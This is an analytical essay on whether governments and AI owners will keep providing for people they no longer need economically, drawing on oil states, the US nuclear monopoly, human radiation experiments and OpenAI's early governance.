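Oman, an absolute monarchy on the Gulf, had about as much oil and gas income per head, and one man ruled it from 1970 to 2020.

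| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource income per head, 1995–2014 | Just over $8,000 a year | Just over $8,000 a year |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average, 2010 | 32 | 89 |

The comparison is a little unfair to Equatorial Guinea, which by 2010 had received large oil revenues for only about fifteen years, compared with about forty for Oman. But fifteen years should have been enough to do better than the rest of sub-Saharan Africa. Spending $400 a year on each person's health would have taken 5 per cent of the resource income, and health care is less likely than schooling to lead people to rebel. A ruler who put even a small weight *w* on his people's welfare would probably have spent the money.

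Oman's rulers also began by neglecting their people. Sultan Said, who ruled when oil was discovered in the 1960s, refused to share the income. In 1968 he allotted 75 per cent of his budget to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education. He told British diplomats that they had lost India by educating its people.

By then the sultan faced a revolt in the southern region of Dhofar, which had begun in 1965 and become a Marxist campaign to overthrow the monarchies along the Gulf. In 1970 a second group attacked his forces in the rest of the country. That July, his son Qaboos and Qaboos's British backers deposed him. Within a year, Qaboos had more than doubled public spending. Oman had three schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973. Oil income grew so fast that he could also keep enlarging the army, and by 1976 he had defeated the rebels.

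Qaboos may simply have cared more about Omanis than his father did. Before the coup, he complained privately that his father was cut off from the people. But he also told the British that rapid development was important for stability, and they helped him take the throne because the revolt alarmed them. The revolt therefore helped decide which man would rule and gave the new sultan a reason to be generous.

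To see whether the pattern held elsewhere, Eibl and Hertog used worldwide data on movements that seriously threatened a regime. They used unthreatened countries to estimate how each threatened country would have developed without the threat. In oil states where a movement tried to take over the central government, secondary-school enrolment over the next 15 years was 15 percentage points higher than in oil states without such a threat. The evidence on primary schools was mixed. Threatened rulers without oil did not consistently improve welfare, probably because they couldn't afford both military and welfare spending. Neither did oil-rich rulers who faced separatists, whom better public services are unlikely to satisfy.

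Obiang has faced coup plots but no mass movement on the scale of Oman's. His uncle, whom he overthrew, had killed or driven into exile a large part of the population, including many educated people, which may have left few who could organise such a movement. If so, severe oppression can leave people unable to frighten a ruler into treating them better.

### Citizens, migrants and Norwegians

The Gulf monarchies share their oil and gas wealth generously with their citizens but share very little with the migrants who do most of the work. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners. Citizens receive free schooling and healthcare, and many have well-paid government jobs. A migrant builder's right to stay usually depends on his employer, and the government can deport him if he strikes.

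The Gulf's rulers need migrants' labour more than their citizens', yet they look after their citizens better. This is some evidence against the idea that rulers look after people because they need their labour. They can replace any particular migrant, but they can't deport citizens so easily, and citizens could overthrow them. As in the Congo, being useful gave people little protection when they couldn't safely refuse to work. Gulf rulers may also care more about their own nationals.

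Norway's government shares the country's oil wealth with its people even though it faces no threat of revolution. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) value Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the state's oil income, at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per inhabitant. But Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil.

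Norway also still needs its people. Drago and Laine list it among countries that earn most of their income from resources, but by their own figures oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's state revenue, compared with 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. A Norwegian government that ruined its workforce would lose much of the other 70 per cent. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can manage a large windfall well, but not how it would behave if it did not need its taxpayers.

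### Oil and autocracy

Whether rulers share oil money is a separate question from whether the money keeps them in power. In one of the most cited studies on the subject, the political scientist Michael Ross argued in 2001 that oil hinders democracy. Rulers with oil can keep taxes low, buy supporters and pay for repression.

Early studies like his mostly compared countries over a few decades. But Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in much more than oil, and some of those other differences could explain why only Denmark is a democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing each country with itself over a long period, in some cases from 1800. They found no systematic tendency for resources to make countries less democratic. Most of the 53 resource-reliant states they examined individually had become more democratic.

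In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) re-analysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. No country produced $100 of oil per head (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries, so rulers there had little oil money to misuse. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, just as the oil price rose sharply.

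The data fit this history. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it. The ratio rises to about five if only countries producing at least $500 of oil per head count as oil producers. This also undermines Haber and Menaldo's point about the 53 states, because although many of them had become more democratic, countries without oil had changed more.

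Ross was defending his own theory, and others still doubt it. Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that events peculiar to the Middle East and North Africa created what looks like a worldwide effect. The effect also seems to depend on the kind of regime a country already has. Caselli and Tesei (2011) found in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* that windfalls had no effect on the political system in democracies but made some autocracies more autocratic, mainly those not yet deeply entrenched.

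The evidence that oil makes people's lives worse is weaker than the evidence that it helps autocrats. Eibl and Hertog point out that many studies compare oil states with other countries of the same income. This comparison can make oil look harmful even where it has improved health and schooling, because a country that oil has just made rich will have fewer doctors and graduates than one that got rich by training them. Some studies that avoid this problem find that resources help. Since about 1980, oil has probably helped some autocrats keep power, but what they do for their people varies enormously.

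### Soldiers and taxes on the rich

Governments have also needed people to fight for them. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) studied thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They argue that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century by moving and supplying huge numbers of men, and that precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth.

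Governments may have treated people better because they needed soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites the historian Charles Tilly for the view that states became more responsive because they relied on their people for taxes and military service. Scheve and Stasavage argue that mass war also led to heavy taxes on the rich, because governments that conscripted the sons of the poor had to respond to demands that the rich contribute their money. The top rate of American income tax, for example, rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918.

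Wars are also expensive, so governments might have taxed the rich just as heavily without any concern for fairness. Taxes on the rich rose more in countries that mobilised for the First World War than in those that did not, but the latter also had smaller bills. A ruler can conscript millions without giving them rights, as the tsars did. Soldiers gain influence when they can refuse to fight, and the last tsar fell in 1917 after the troops in his capital mutinied.

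### From oil to AI

Drago and Laine argue that AI could do to the whole world what oil has done to the worst-governed oil states. They call this the intelligence curse. Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden coup or AI revolt.

Both arguments start from the premise that large organisations serve people mainly because they depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish deliberate pressure, such as voting and boycotts, from the pressure that comes from needing people's work and cooperation. They think people underestimate the second because nobody has seen a society without it. Drago and Laine go further and say that powerful actors do not care about people out of goodness. That is too strong, and they themselves credit moral change and growing wealth for some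 of the improvement in how states treat people. Their argument would still work with the weaker premise that goodwill alone has rarely protected people for long.

They also assume that AI will do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, and that a few owners will receive the income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) explains how this could happen. While AI is a tool, people earn wages because human thought is still scarce. Once AI can do every essential task, the computers and robots it runs on become the scarce resource, and their owners' share of income rises towards 100 per cent. Ownership is already very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, the United States scores 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for ownership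 of public shares.

Some jobs might survive because people prefer a human to do them. Drago and Laine reply that parents may still want human teachers, but that nobody with money will have a reason to fund the schools.

The next step in the argument is that governments will live on taxes from AI companies and lose their financial reason to invest in people. AI could be worse than oil here. The oil ruler in the earlier example gave up a profit by not building schools, but if AI does all the work, schooling won't raise anyone's taxable earnings, so a ruler would give up no profit by neglecting it. Oil also runs out, which is why Saudi Arabia wants its people to develop other industries, but a government funded by AI would not have that incentive.

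Oil began to hinder democracy when governments took the profits from foreign companies. If AI companies instead keep most of their profits, a government may no longer need its citizens' taxes but may depend heavily on a few firms, which could then demand a great deal in return.

The last premise is that people won't be able to force anyone to share. Strikes don't work if nobody needs the strikers' labor. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to help governments stop protests before they grow, and machines could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire. Each loss of influence also makes the others harder to reverse. For example, a company that profits from replacing workers can use the money to influence the law and public opinion, which helps it replace more workers.

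Drago and Laine expect people to stay in charge of AI at least for a while, so their main concern is how a few owners will treat everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think the owners and rulers could lose control too, because competitors who let AI make decisions may outcompete those who insist on making them themselves.

One objection to both is that sharing would become cheap. A basic income that takes 20 per cent of today's output would take only 2 per cent if output grew tenfold. Drago and Laine answer that a country which taxes AI to pay for a basic income could fall behind its rivals, although a tax of 2 per cent seems unlikely to make the difference often. Kulveit and colleagues answer more convincingly that some things would stay expensive. AI systems would compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, so food and housing could become unaffordable even in a very rich economy.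 The sacrifice *c* required to help others would then not fall to nearly zero, and a slight concern for them might not be enough.

### A mistaken claim about Saudi Arabia and Oman

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, partly because AI could make governments less responsive to their citizens. To support this, they claim that oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman don't need their citizens' labour and that most of these citizens live in abject poverty.

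The claim that oil states leave most of their citizens destitute is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both are high-income countries, and a child death rate of nine in 1,000 is too low for a country where most people are destitute. Eibl and Hertog use "abject poverty" to describe Equatorial Guinea, which they contrast with Oman. The claim has more basis in Venezuela, where most households fell into poverty in the 2010s, but that happened as the oil economy collapsed.

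The error matters for the wider argument, though not for the case for taxing tokens, which rests mainly on who would otherwise receive the income from AI. If most Saudis and Omanis were destitute, oil states would be evidence that people become poor whenever their government doesn't need their work. In fact, autocrats who didn't need their citizens' work have often provided for them, and fear of revolt was one of the main reasons. AI might give rulers the wealth to provide for people while removing that fear.

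Drago and Laine expect that surveillance and cheap armed drones would make revolts hopeless. They also doubt that concessions last, since a ruler can return to repression once the danger has passed. Oman, which they describe correctly, is evidence against this second point, because Qaboos kept the schools and clinics for more than forty years after he defeated the rebels. Eibl and Hertog note that cutting popular services gives people a reason to organise, but this deters a ruler only if an organised public could still threaten him.

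### Votes when persuasion is cheap

People could still have votes even if nobody needs them as workers or soldiers. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) models a ruling elite that needs majority support but can pay to change people's minds. In each period, the elite wants one of two policies and can't be sure which it will want next. Persuading each additional person costs more, so shifting 20 per cent of the public costs more than twice as much as shifting 10 per cent.

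For example, suppose getting its way is worth 9 to the elite and shifting a share *x* of the public costs 100*x*². Seventy per cent of people support the policy the elite wants today, but there is an even chance that the elite will want the opposite tomorrow. If it does nothing now, it may have to shift 20 per cent of the public tomorrow at a cost of 4, so its expected cost is 2. If it lowers support to about 63 per cent today, the cost is 0.44 now and an expected 0.89 tomorrow, or 1.33 in total.

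The elite therefore pays to weaken support for a policy it currently likes. Kunievsky calls this a pull towards polarisation, meaning here an even split in opinion. An even split is useful to the elite because a small shift in opinion either way will produce a majority.

Cheaper persuasion makes it worthwhile for the elite to overturn larger majorities. At the original price, overturning a 95 per cent majority would cost about 20, more than twice what victory is worth. If AI cut the price to a quarter, it would cost about 5 and the elite would go ahead.

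The result changes if two opposed elites take turns in power. Either can easily sway a divided public, but its rival can also easily win it back, so an elite may try to build a majority too large for the rival to overturn. Easier persuasion can then make the public either more divided or more united.

Kunievsky does not say whether the elite is selfish, and a benevolent one could use the same methods to win support for a good policy. Kunievsky also assumes that the elite, with enough resources, can persuade people of anything, whatever they see for themselves. This assumption is doubtful for people who can't afford food. But most people escape even a serious famine and learn of it mainly from others. A government that could easily change their beliefs might keep its majority without feeding the hungry.

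### Institutions built before the windfall

Norway is the best evidence for optimism, and Caselli and Tesei's results suggest that it isn't a lucky exception. So does a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), cited by Drago and Laine, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, offers an explanation based on a formal model. Leaders who can already do as they please when the money arrives have little reason to limit their own power afterwards. If the same is true of AI, democracies should strengthen their institutions before it replaces most workers.

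The economist Paul Krugman argues in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (2026) that AI would have done less damage in the America of the 1950s, when taxes on the rich were high and regulators were strong. He thinks a few billionaires now have so much political influence that AI's harms will probably be greater, unless those harms provoke a backlash.

Norway's institutions have also never had to work without the public's cooperation. The Norwegians who work in its courts and ministries can refuse an unlawful order, and its government still needs people to work and pay taxes. No democracy has had a windfall that made almost all of its citizens economically unnecessary, so the evidence from oil can't show whether institutions would survive one.

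One way to prepare would be universal basic capital, which Growiec and colleagues discuss. Everyone would own part of the computers and robots that earn most of the income. This could be more secure than a basic income, which a government can cut in any year's budget. But people would still need courts to protect their shares, and a government that no longer needed the shareholders would have less reason to obey the courts.

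## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. American leaders could now kill hundreds of thousands of foreigners, who had no vote in the elections those leaders still had to face.

In April 1945, two weeks after Harry Truman became president, Secretary of War Henry Stimson briefed him on the atomic bomb project. In *Memo of Discussion with Truman*, Stimson (1945) wrote that the country's lead had placed "a certain moral responsibility" on it, and that whether to share the weapon would become a primary question of foreign policy.

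American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki on 9 August. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) cites estimates that 70,000 to 80,000 people died immediately in Hiroshima and 35,000 to 40,000 in Nagasaki. The firebombing of Tokyo that March had killed 80,000 to 100,000, and most American leaders saw the new weapon as a continuation of this kind of bombing. About 86 per cent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of its use.

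The air force already had orders to drop further bombs as they became ready. On 10 August General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, told the army's chief of staff that a third bomb might be ready in about a week, according to *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb* (1945). Truman halted the atomic bombing the same day. He told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Japan surrendered within days.

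The United States then had very few bombs. The Department of Energy (1993) and Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, give different totals, but both report a small stockpile until 1948.

| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

Hardly anyone knew these numbers at the time. In January 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the atomic energy law and had just become chairman of the congressional committee overseeing atomic energy, said he did not know how many bombs the country had. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes his complaint that peacetime America had never attempted secrecy on this scale.

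### The Baruch Plan

American leaders expected to lose the monopoly. Early in 1946 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, estimated in *Guidance as to the Military Implications of a United Nations Commission* that another great power would need fifteen to twenty years to build a bomb, or five to seven if advanced countries helped with the equipment. The Soviet Union built one in four, partly because its spies had obtained American designs. The Joint Chiefs thought that America's concentrated industry made the country an unusually good target. They concluded that the United States should lead the world towards international control while it was still ahead.

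A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, worked out a plan with advisers led by David Lilienthal, who later chaired the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). They proposed an international authority that would itself run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to reactors. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepted that the monopoly could not last and that sharing knowledge would only end it sooner. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan would have relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement, without immediate punishment.

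Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its veto to escape it. He also wanted the controls to be working before the United States gave up its bombs. In June 1946, five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order, with every country first destroying its bombs within three months, without inspection. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* quotes Truman's refusal to "throw away our gun" until he was sure that others could not arm.

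Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its own bomb programme while the Americans kept their weapons. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have disarmed without knowing whether the Soviets were secretly building a bomb. The talks could therefore have failed even if both governments had cared a good deal about everyone else. Stalin may have had no intention of accepting any plan, since his scientists were already working on a bomb.

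Baruch's offer is weak evidence of generosity, because the Joint Chiefs favoured international control for the sake of American safety. They also doubted that it could work. They wrote that no great power would trust foreign inspectors and that inspectors in American factories would violate commercial secrets.

### Threats, and the Berlin blockade

A few people wanted to use the monopoly to coerce the Soviet Union. At a meeting in London in September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes told the Soviet foreign minister, partly as a joke, that he would pull out an atomic bomb if the Soviets kept stalling. The talks failed anyway. Stimson had warned Truman that month that negotiating with the bomb on display would only make the Soviets more suspicious.

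In a paper of early 1946, Groves wrote that if America were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. In Britain, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for pressing the Soviet Union to accept international control, even at the risk of war. The historian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread in the American military, although leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked striking first.

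Truman never adopted the idea of preventive war. In August 1950, a year after the monopoly had ended, his navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested a war to compel peace. Truman disowned the proposal and said on the radio that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

The hardest test came in June 1948, when Stalin blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin despite the American monopoly. The United States and Britain supplied the city by air for nearly a year, until he lifted the blockade. Truman also sent B-29 bombers to Britain, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, but these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs.

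On 21 July, with the blockade a few weeks old, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to hand the bombs from the AEC to the armed forces. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) reconstructs the meeting from Lilienthal's diary. Forrestal argued that divided control could cause fatal confusion in a surprise attack, and that soldiers needed practice with a weapon they might have to use. Truman replied that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it was used "to wipe out women and children and unarmed people." The army secretary complained that spending 98 per cent of the atomic energy money on weapons made no sense if nobody would use them. Two days later Truman told his cabinet that he had refused Forrestal's request.

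Truman kept open the option of using the bomb. In September 1948 he accepted the National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, which left the decision to use atomic weapons to the president and advised against making it in advance. He told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to order an atomic attack, but that he would if it became necessary.

### Why the United States held back

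The shortage of bombs is a good explanation for the first few years. The *Harmon Report* (May 1949), written by a committee of officers, considered a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities, more than the previous year's 50 bombs could have covered. It estimated that the attack could kill up to 2.7 million people, about a tenth of the cities' population, without making the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet Union had recently lost around ten times as many people in a war that it won. But the shortage doesn't explain why Truman made so few threats, because the number of bombs was secret and he could have bluffed.

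The Soviet army was another reason for caution. In 1950, when the United States had several times as many bombs as in 1948, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* still called it doubtful that even a completely successful atomic attack would stop Soviet forces from occupying Western Europe. The risk that the Soviets would respond to an attack in this way would have deterred an American president who cared about Western Europeans or simply needed them as allies.

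Americans disliked starting wars, but Allen (1948), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs*, warned that once a war began, the public might force a reluctant president to use the bomb to save American soldiers. The National Security Council thought that Western Europeans, who relied on the bomb for protection, would condemn any promise not to use it. It also wanted to keep the question of whether using the bomb was moral from the American public until an emergency. Voters and allies might therefore have restrained a president who wanted to attack first, but they did little to protect Soviet civilians in a war that the Soviet Union had started.

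Truman's moral aversion to the bomb is harder to assess, because Lilienthal, the main witness, shared it. Lilienthal wanted to keep the bombs out of military hands, and in his diary he may have portrayed Truman too favorably because Truman agreed with him. Truman would also have refused Forrestal if he had wanted to keep the power to himself. He also approved tests of better bombs and let the stockpile grow. Still, when he halted the atomic attacks on 10 August 1945, he gave up a weapon against Japan before it had surrendered, and a shortage of bombs or fear of the Soviet army does not easily explain that decision.

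In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) makes the best-known case that morality mattered more generally. She points out that fear of nuclear retaliation can't explain restraint towards countries that had no means to retaliate. She argues that a taboo developed, a shared belief that using nuclear weapons was wrong, which made leaders less likely to use them.

To test this, Tannenwald looked at how officials reasoned in private. If only material interests mattered, they should have discussed targets, the supply of bombs and the danger of a wider war. If the taboo mattered, some should have called the weapon simply wrong, or complained that other people's objections limited what they could do. She found both kinds of reasoning during the Korean War, which began in 1950. The Joint Chiefs said that they had too few bombs to spare and few good targets, and that a disappointing result would make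 the weapon less frightening elsewhere. But a State Department official warned that the world saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning", and Paul Nitze, a hawkish adviser, considered nuclear weapons offensive to all morality. *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech* recounts that in 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wanted to "remove the taboo", which suggests that he felt constrained by it.

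Tannenwald's critics think material interests can explain most of this. *Containing the Atom*, an essay on Nitze, attributes American restraint to calculations about military usefulness and reputation. Tannenwald can reply that using the bomb would harm a country's reputation only if other people already thought it wrong. But this reply makes her account hard to refute. She can appeal to both interests and morality, while her opponents have to explain everything without morality, so her account will nearly always fit more of the evidence.

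Other critics doubt how strong the taboo is. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war in which an atomic attack on an Iranian city could save 20,000 American soldiers. Most approved of the attack, much as Allen would have predicted.

The taboo came too late to explain American restraint during the monopoly years. By Tannenwald's own account, the bomb carried no special stigma in 1945, and one began to emerge only in the 1950s. The shortage of bombs and the Soviet army are probably enough to explain why Truman did not start a war. His own revulsion better explains why he stopped the atomic bombing after Nagasaki and kept the bombs in civilian hands, and those decisions helped to create the taboo.

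### One owner or several

The economist Kaushik Basu observed in Mint in 2026 that atomic bombs were used in war only when one country had them, and that restraint took hold only after other countries acquired them. He thinks the same logic may apply to AI.

Basu's first observation is correct, and Japan's inability to retaliate with nuclear weapons probably made the decision to bomb it easier. But both attacks came within four days, at the end of a war in which armies were already killing civilians on that scale, so they can't settle whether one controller is safer than several. The United States then held its monopoly for four years, including the Berlin crisis, without using the bomb again. It also didn't use nuclear weapons in Korea, when the Soviet Union had them but had little ability to hit American cities. Mutual fear may explain much of the restraint after the late 1950s, but it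 also brought the two countries close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

### Patients and islanders

The programme also endangered people who were no threat to anyone. In August 1944 a vial of plutonium burst in the face of a chemist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and he swallowed some of the plutonium. His doctors could not tell how much stayed in his body. To find a way to estimate this, the programme's doctors injected plutonium into eighteen hospital patients between April 1945 and July 1947 and measured how much they excreted. President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) published a detailed account in 1995.

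The method worked, and laboratories still use a version of it. But nobody expected the patients to benefit. The doctors believed such small doses would cause no immediate illness, and apparently they caused none. The doctors also knew that cancer might follow in ten or twenty years, and that they could avoid this risk entirely by choosing patients who would die sooner. Only one of the sixteen patients whose charts survived had a record of consent. He was the only patient they injected after the AEC began to require it in April 1947. ACHRE found evidence that doctors at Rochester and in California never told their patients that the injections were part of an experiment.

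The purpose was to protect plutonium workers, whom the project needed. The project also needed the patients, but they could not refuse because nobody had told them what was being done to them. Congolese villagers had also been needed and unable to refuse, though in their case because Leopold's agents used guns to force them.

Officials later kept the experiments secret mainly to protect themselves. In February 1947 an AEC officer advised against releasing a report on two of the patients, partly because it could lead to a "devastating lawsuit". ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction* concludes that the reasons for secrecy were legal liability and public relations, and evidently not national security. Fear of being sued or exposed led the AEC to tell doctors to get consent in future, but also to hide the experiments that had not met the new rule. The full report on the injections was not available to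 the public until 1971. When researchers re-examined three survivors in 1973, they hid the purpose from two and misled the third.

The people of the Marshall Islands, in the Pacific, knew about the bomb but could do little to stop the tests. The American government cared enough to move islanders away from the explosions, but it did not make sure that they had enough food. In early 1946 an American naval officer asked the 167 inhabitants of Bikini to leave so that the navy could test bombs there, and told them that it was for the good of mankind. The navy moved them to Rongerik, an atoll with too little food, and by early 1948 they were close to starving. It also moved the people of Enewetak, and tested three bombs there in the spring of 1948.

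American nuclear tests did worse harm after the monopoly had ended. In 1954 fallout from a hydrogen bomb burned people on Rongelap, and American doctors then studied them for decades. The islanders petitioned the United Nations that year to stop the tests, but the United States continued them until 1958. It governed the islands on behalf of the United Nations, where it had a veto, so no independent authority could overrule it. A tribunal eventually awarded the islanders compensation, but its fund was far too small to pay the full amount.

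### What AI might share with the bomb

A company or government with the most advanced AI might also lose its lead sooner than it expects. AI would be hard to inspect for a reason similar to that for atomic energy. The Joint Chiefs observed that materials for peaceful atomic energy could quickly become bombs, and the same computer chips can run a medical model or one that attacks power grids. The Joint Chiefs also expected an arms race if control failed, as many people now do with AI. Senators could not find out how many bombs their country had, and legislators today may similarly not know what an AI company's unreleased models can do.

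But the bomb was nearly useless for governing. Truman could not use it to break a strike, collect taxes or win the 1948 election, and he needed tens of thousands of workers to build it. He therefore depended on Americans as much as any earlier president had. Obedient AI could do the work and police the population. It might also sabotage a rival's laboratory without destroying the surrounding city, which would make Groves's proposal much easier to carry out.

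The bomb was also too destructive to use selectively, which may have made restraint easier. Suppose a ruler gives a stranger's life a weight of 0.001, compared with 1 for his own. The deaths of 100,000 strangers would still matter to him a hundred times as much as his own death, so he would need an enormous reason to bomb a city. If AI let him pick out the ten people most likely to organise against him, their deaths would matter to him a hundredth as much as his own. So a man who was sincerely horrified by Hiroshima might still order those deaths without much hesitation.

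## OpenAI's promises to share and to hold back

The founders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, set out in 2015 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. They promised that everyone would benefit from it, and later that they would stop competing if a race to build it became reckless. They made these promises years before they had a dangerous technology, and keeping them required almost no sacrifice at first because OpenAI had no products or profits. By May 2026, investors valued its business at $852 billion.

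### A foundation for everyone, with five people in charge

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he saw almost no way to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. *OpenAI email archives*, a collection of messages that emerged through a later lawsuit, also contains the plan Altman sent that June, under which a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide. Altman suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires.

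OpenAI registered as a nonprofit that December. In its founding certificate, included in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), OpenAI declared that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person" and irrevocably dedicated its property to charitable purposes. Altman had also told Musk that OpenAI's rules would require the board's consent to release anything that might endanger humanity. The founders were thus offering to share the benefits of AGI while keeping the decisions about it. The technology founders in the survey described earlier similarly preferred redistribution to regulation, although Altman told Musk that OpenAI would support all regulation.

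### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

By 2017 OpenAI needed more computing power than donations could buy. Ilya Sutskever, who led its research, thought that building AGI might take up to $10 billion of hardware. He, Altman, Musk and another founder, Greg Brockman, agreed to set up a business that could raise that much money. Emails that OpenAI (2024) later published show how they fell out over who would control the business.

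Musk wanted more than half of the shares, initial control of the company and to be chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted, but on 20 September 2017 they wrote to him that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", which he had said he did not want. They also reminded him that he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he hated the job. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship."

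Someone motivated by dominance would be expected to want a job he hated if it showed other people his rank. But Musk had written a week earlier that his control would "change quickly". He expected the board to grow to twelve or sixteen people, and wanted about a quarter of the influence on it. He, Sutskever and Brockman also feared that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI company DeepMind, might become a dictator. OpenAI published the emails while Musk was suing it, so it had a reason to choose ones that made him look bad.

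In the email of 20 September, its two writers told Altman that they had not been able to trust his judgement fully, because his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and they asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. They also admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had kept them from questioning Musk's control. They seem to have sincerely feared a dictatorship, but they had nearly helped to make one possible, partly because they were happy with their shares.

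Musk broke off the talks nine minutes later and left the board the following February. In January 2018 Brockman had assured him that OpenAI would not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race", since it wouldn't matter who won if everyone died. In the same message he called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool. When a promise is both sincere and useful for attracting talented staff, outsiders can't tell which matters more to the person making it.

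### The profit cap and the windfall clause

In 2019 OpenAI created a company that capped how much its investors and employees could make. OpenAI (2019) set the cap for its first investors at 100 times what they put in, and expected to set lower caps for later ones. OpenAI's nonprofit would control the company and own all returns above the caps. TechCrunch pointed out that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap had any effect. But OpenAI expected that if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed its investors, and that nearly all of that value would go to the nonprofit.

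O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) generalized this kind of promise in *The Windfall Clause*. An AI company would commit in advance to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. Profits would be measured against world output, and the share given away would rise in bands, as in an income tax.

Suppose the world produces $120 trillion a year. Under the clause, a company pays 1 per cent of its profits between $120 billion and $1.2 trillion (0.1 and 1 per cent of that output), and 20 per cent of any profits above that. A company with $100 billion in profits pays nothing. One with $3 trillion pays about $11 billion on the lower band and $360 billion on the upper one, or 12 per cent of its profits.

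A company that sees only a one in a thousand chance of earning $3 trillion gives up little by signing the clause, and may gain the goodwill of its staff and of governments. But if the profits arrive, it could keep hundreds of billions of dollars by finding a way out, so the clause depends on courts to enforce it. The clause also leaves open who decides how to spend the money, which in OpenAI's case was the nonprofit's board.

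OpenAI's profit cap may have begun to weaken well before any windfall. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would exceed 600 times after ten years.

### The board dismisses Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive. It said he "was not consistently candid" with it, as Fortune (2023) reported, but gave no details. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its biggest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within days, after a new board replaced most of the directors who had removed him.

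In terms of selectorate theory, OpenAI had misjudged its winning coalition, the people whose support a leader needs to stay in power. Altman formally needed the support of a few directors, but the directors needed the staff and Microsoft, who could leave and take the company's value with them. Many employees also owned shares that they would soon be able to sell. The board's duty was to humanity, which had no similar leverage over it.

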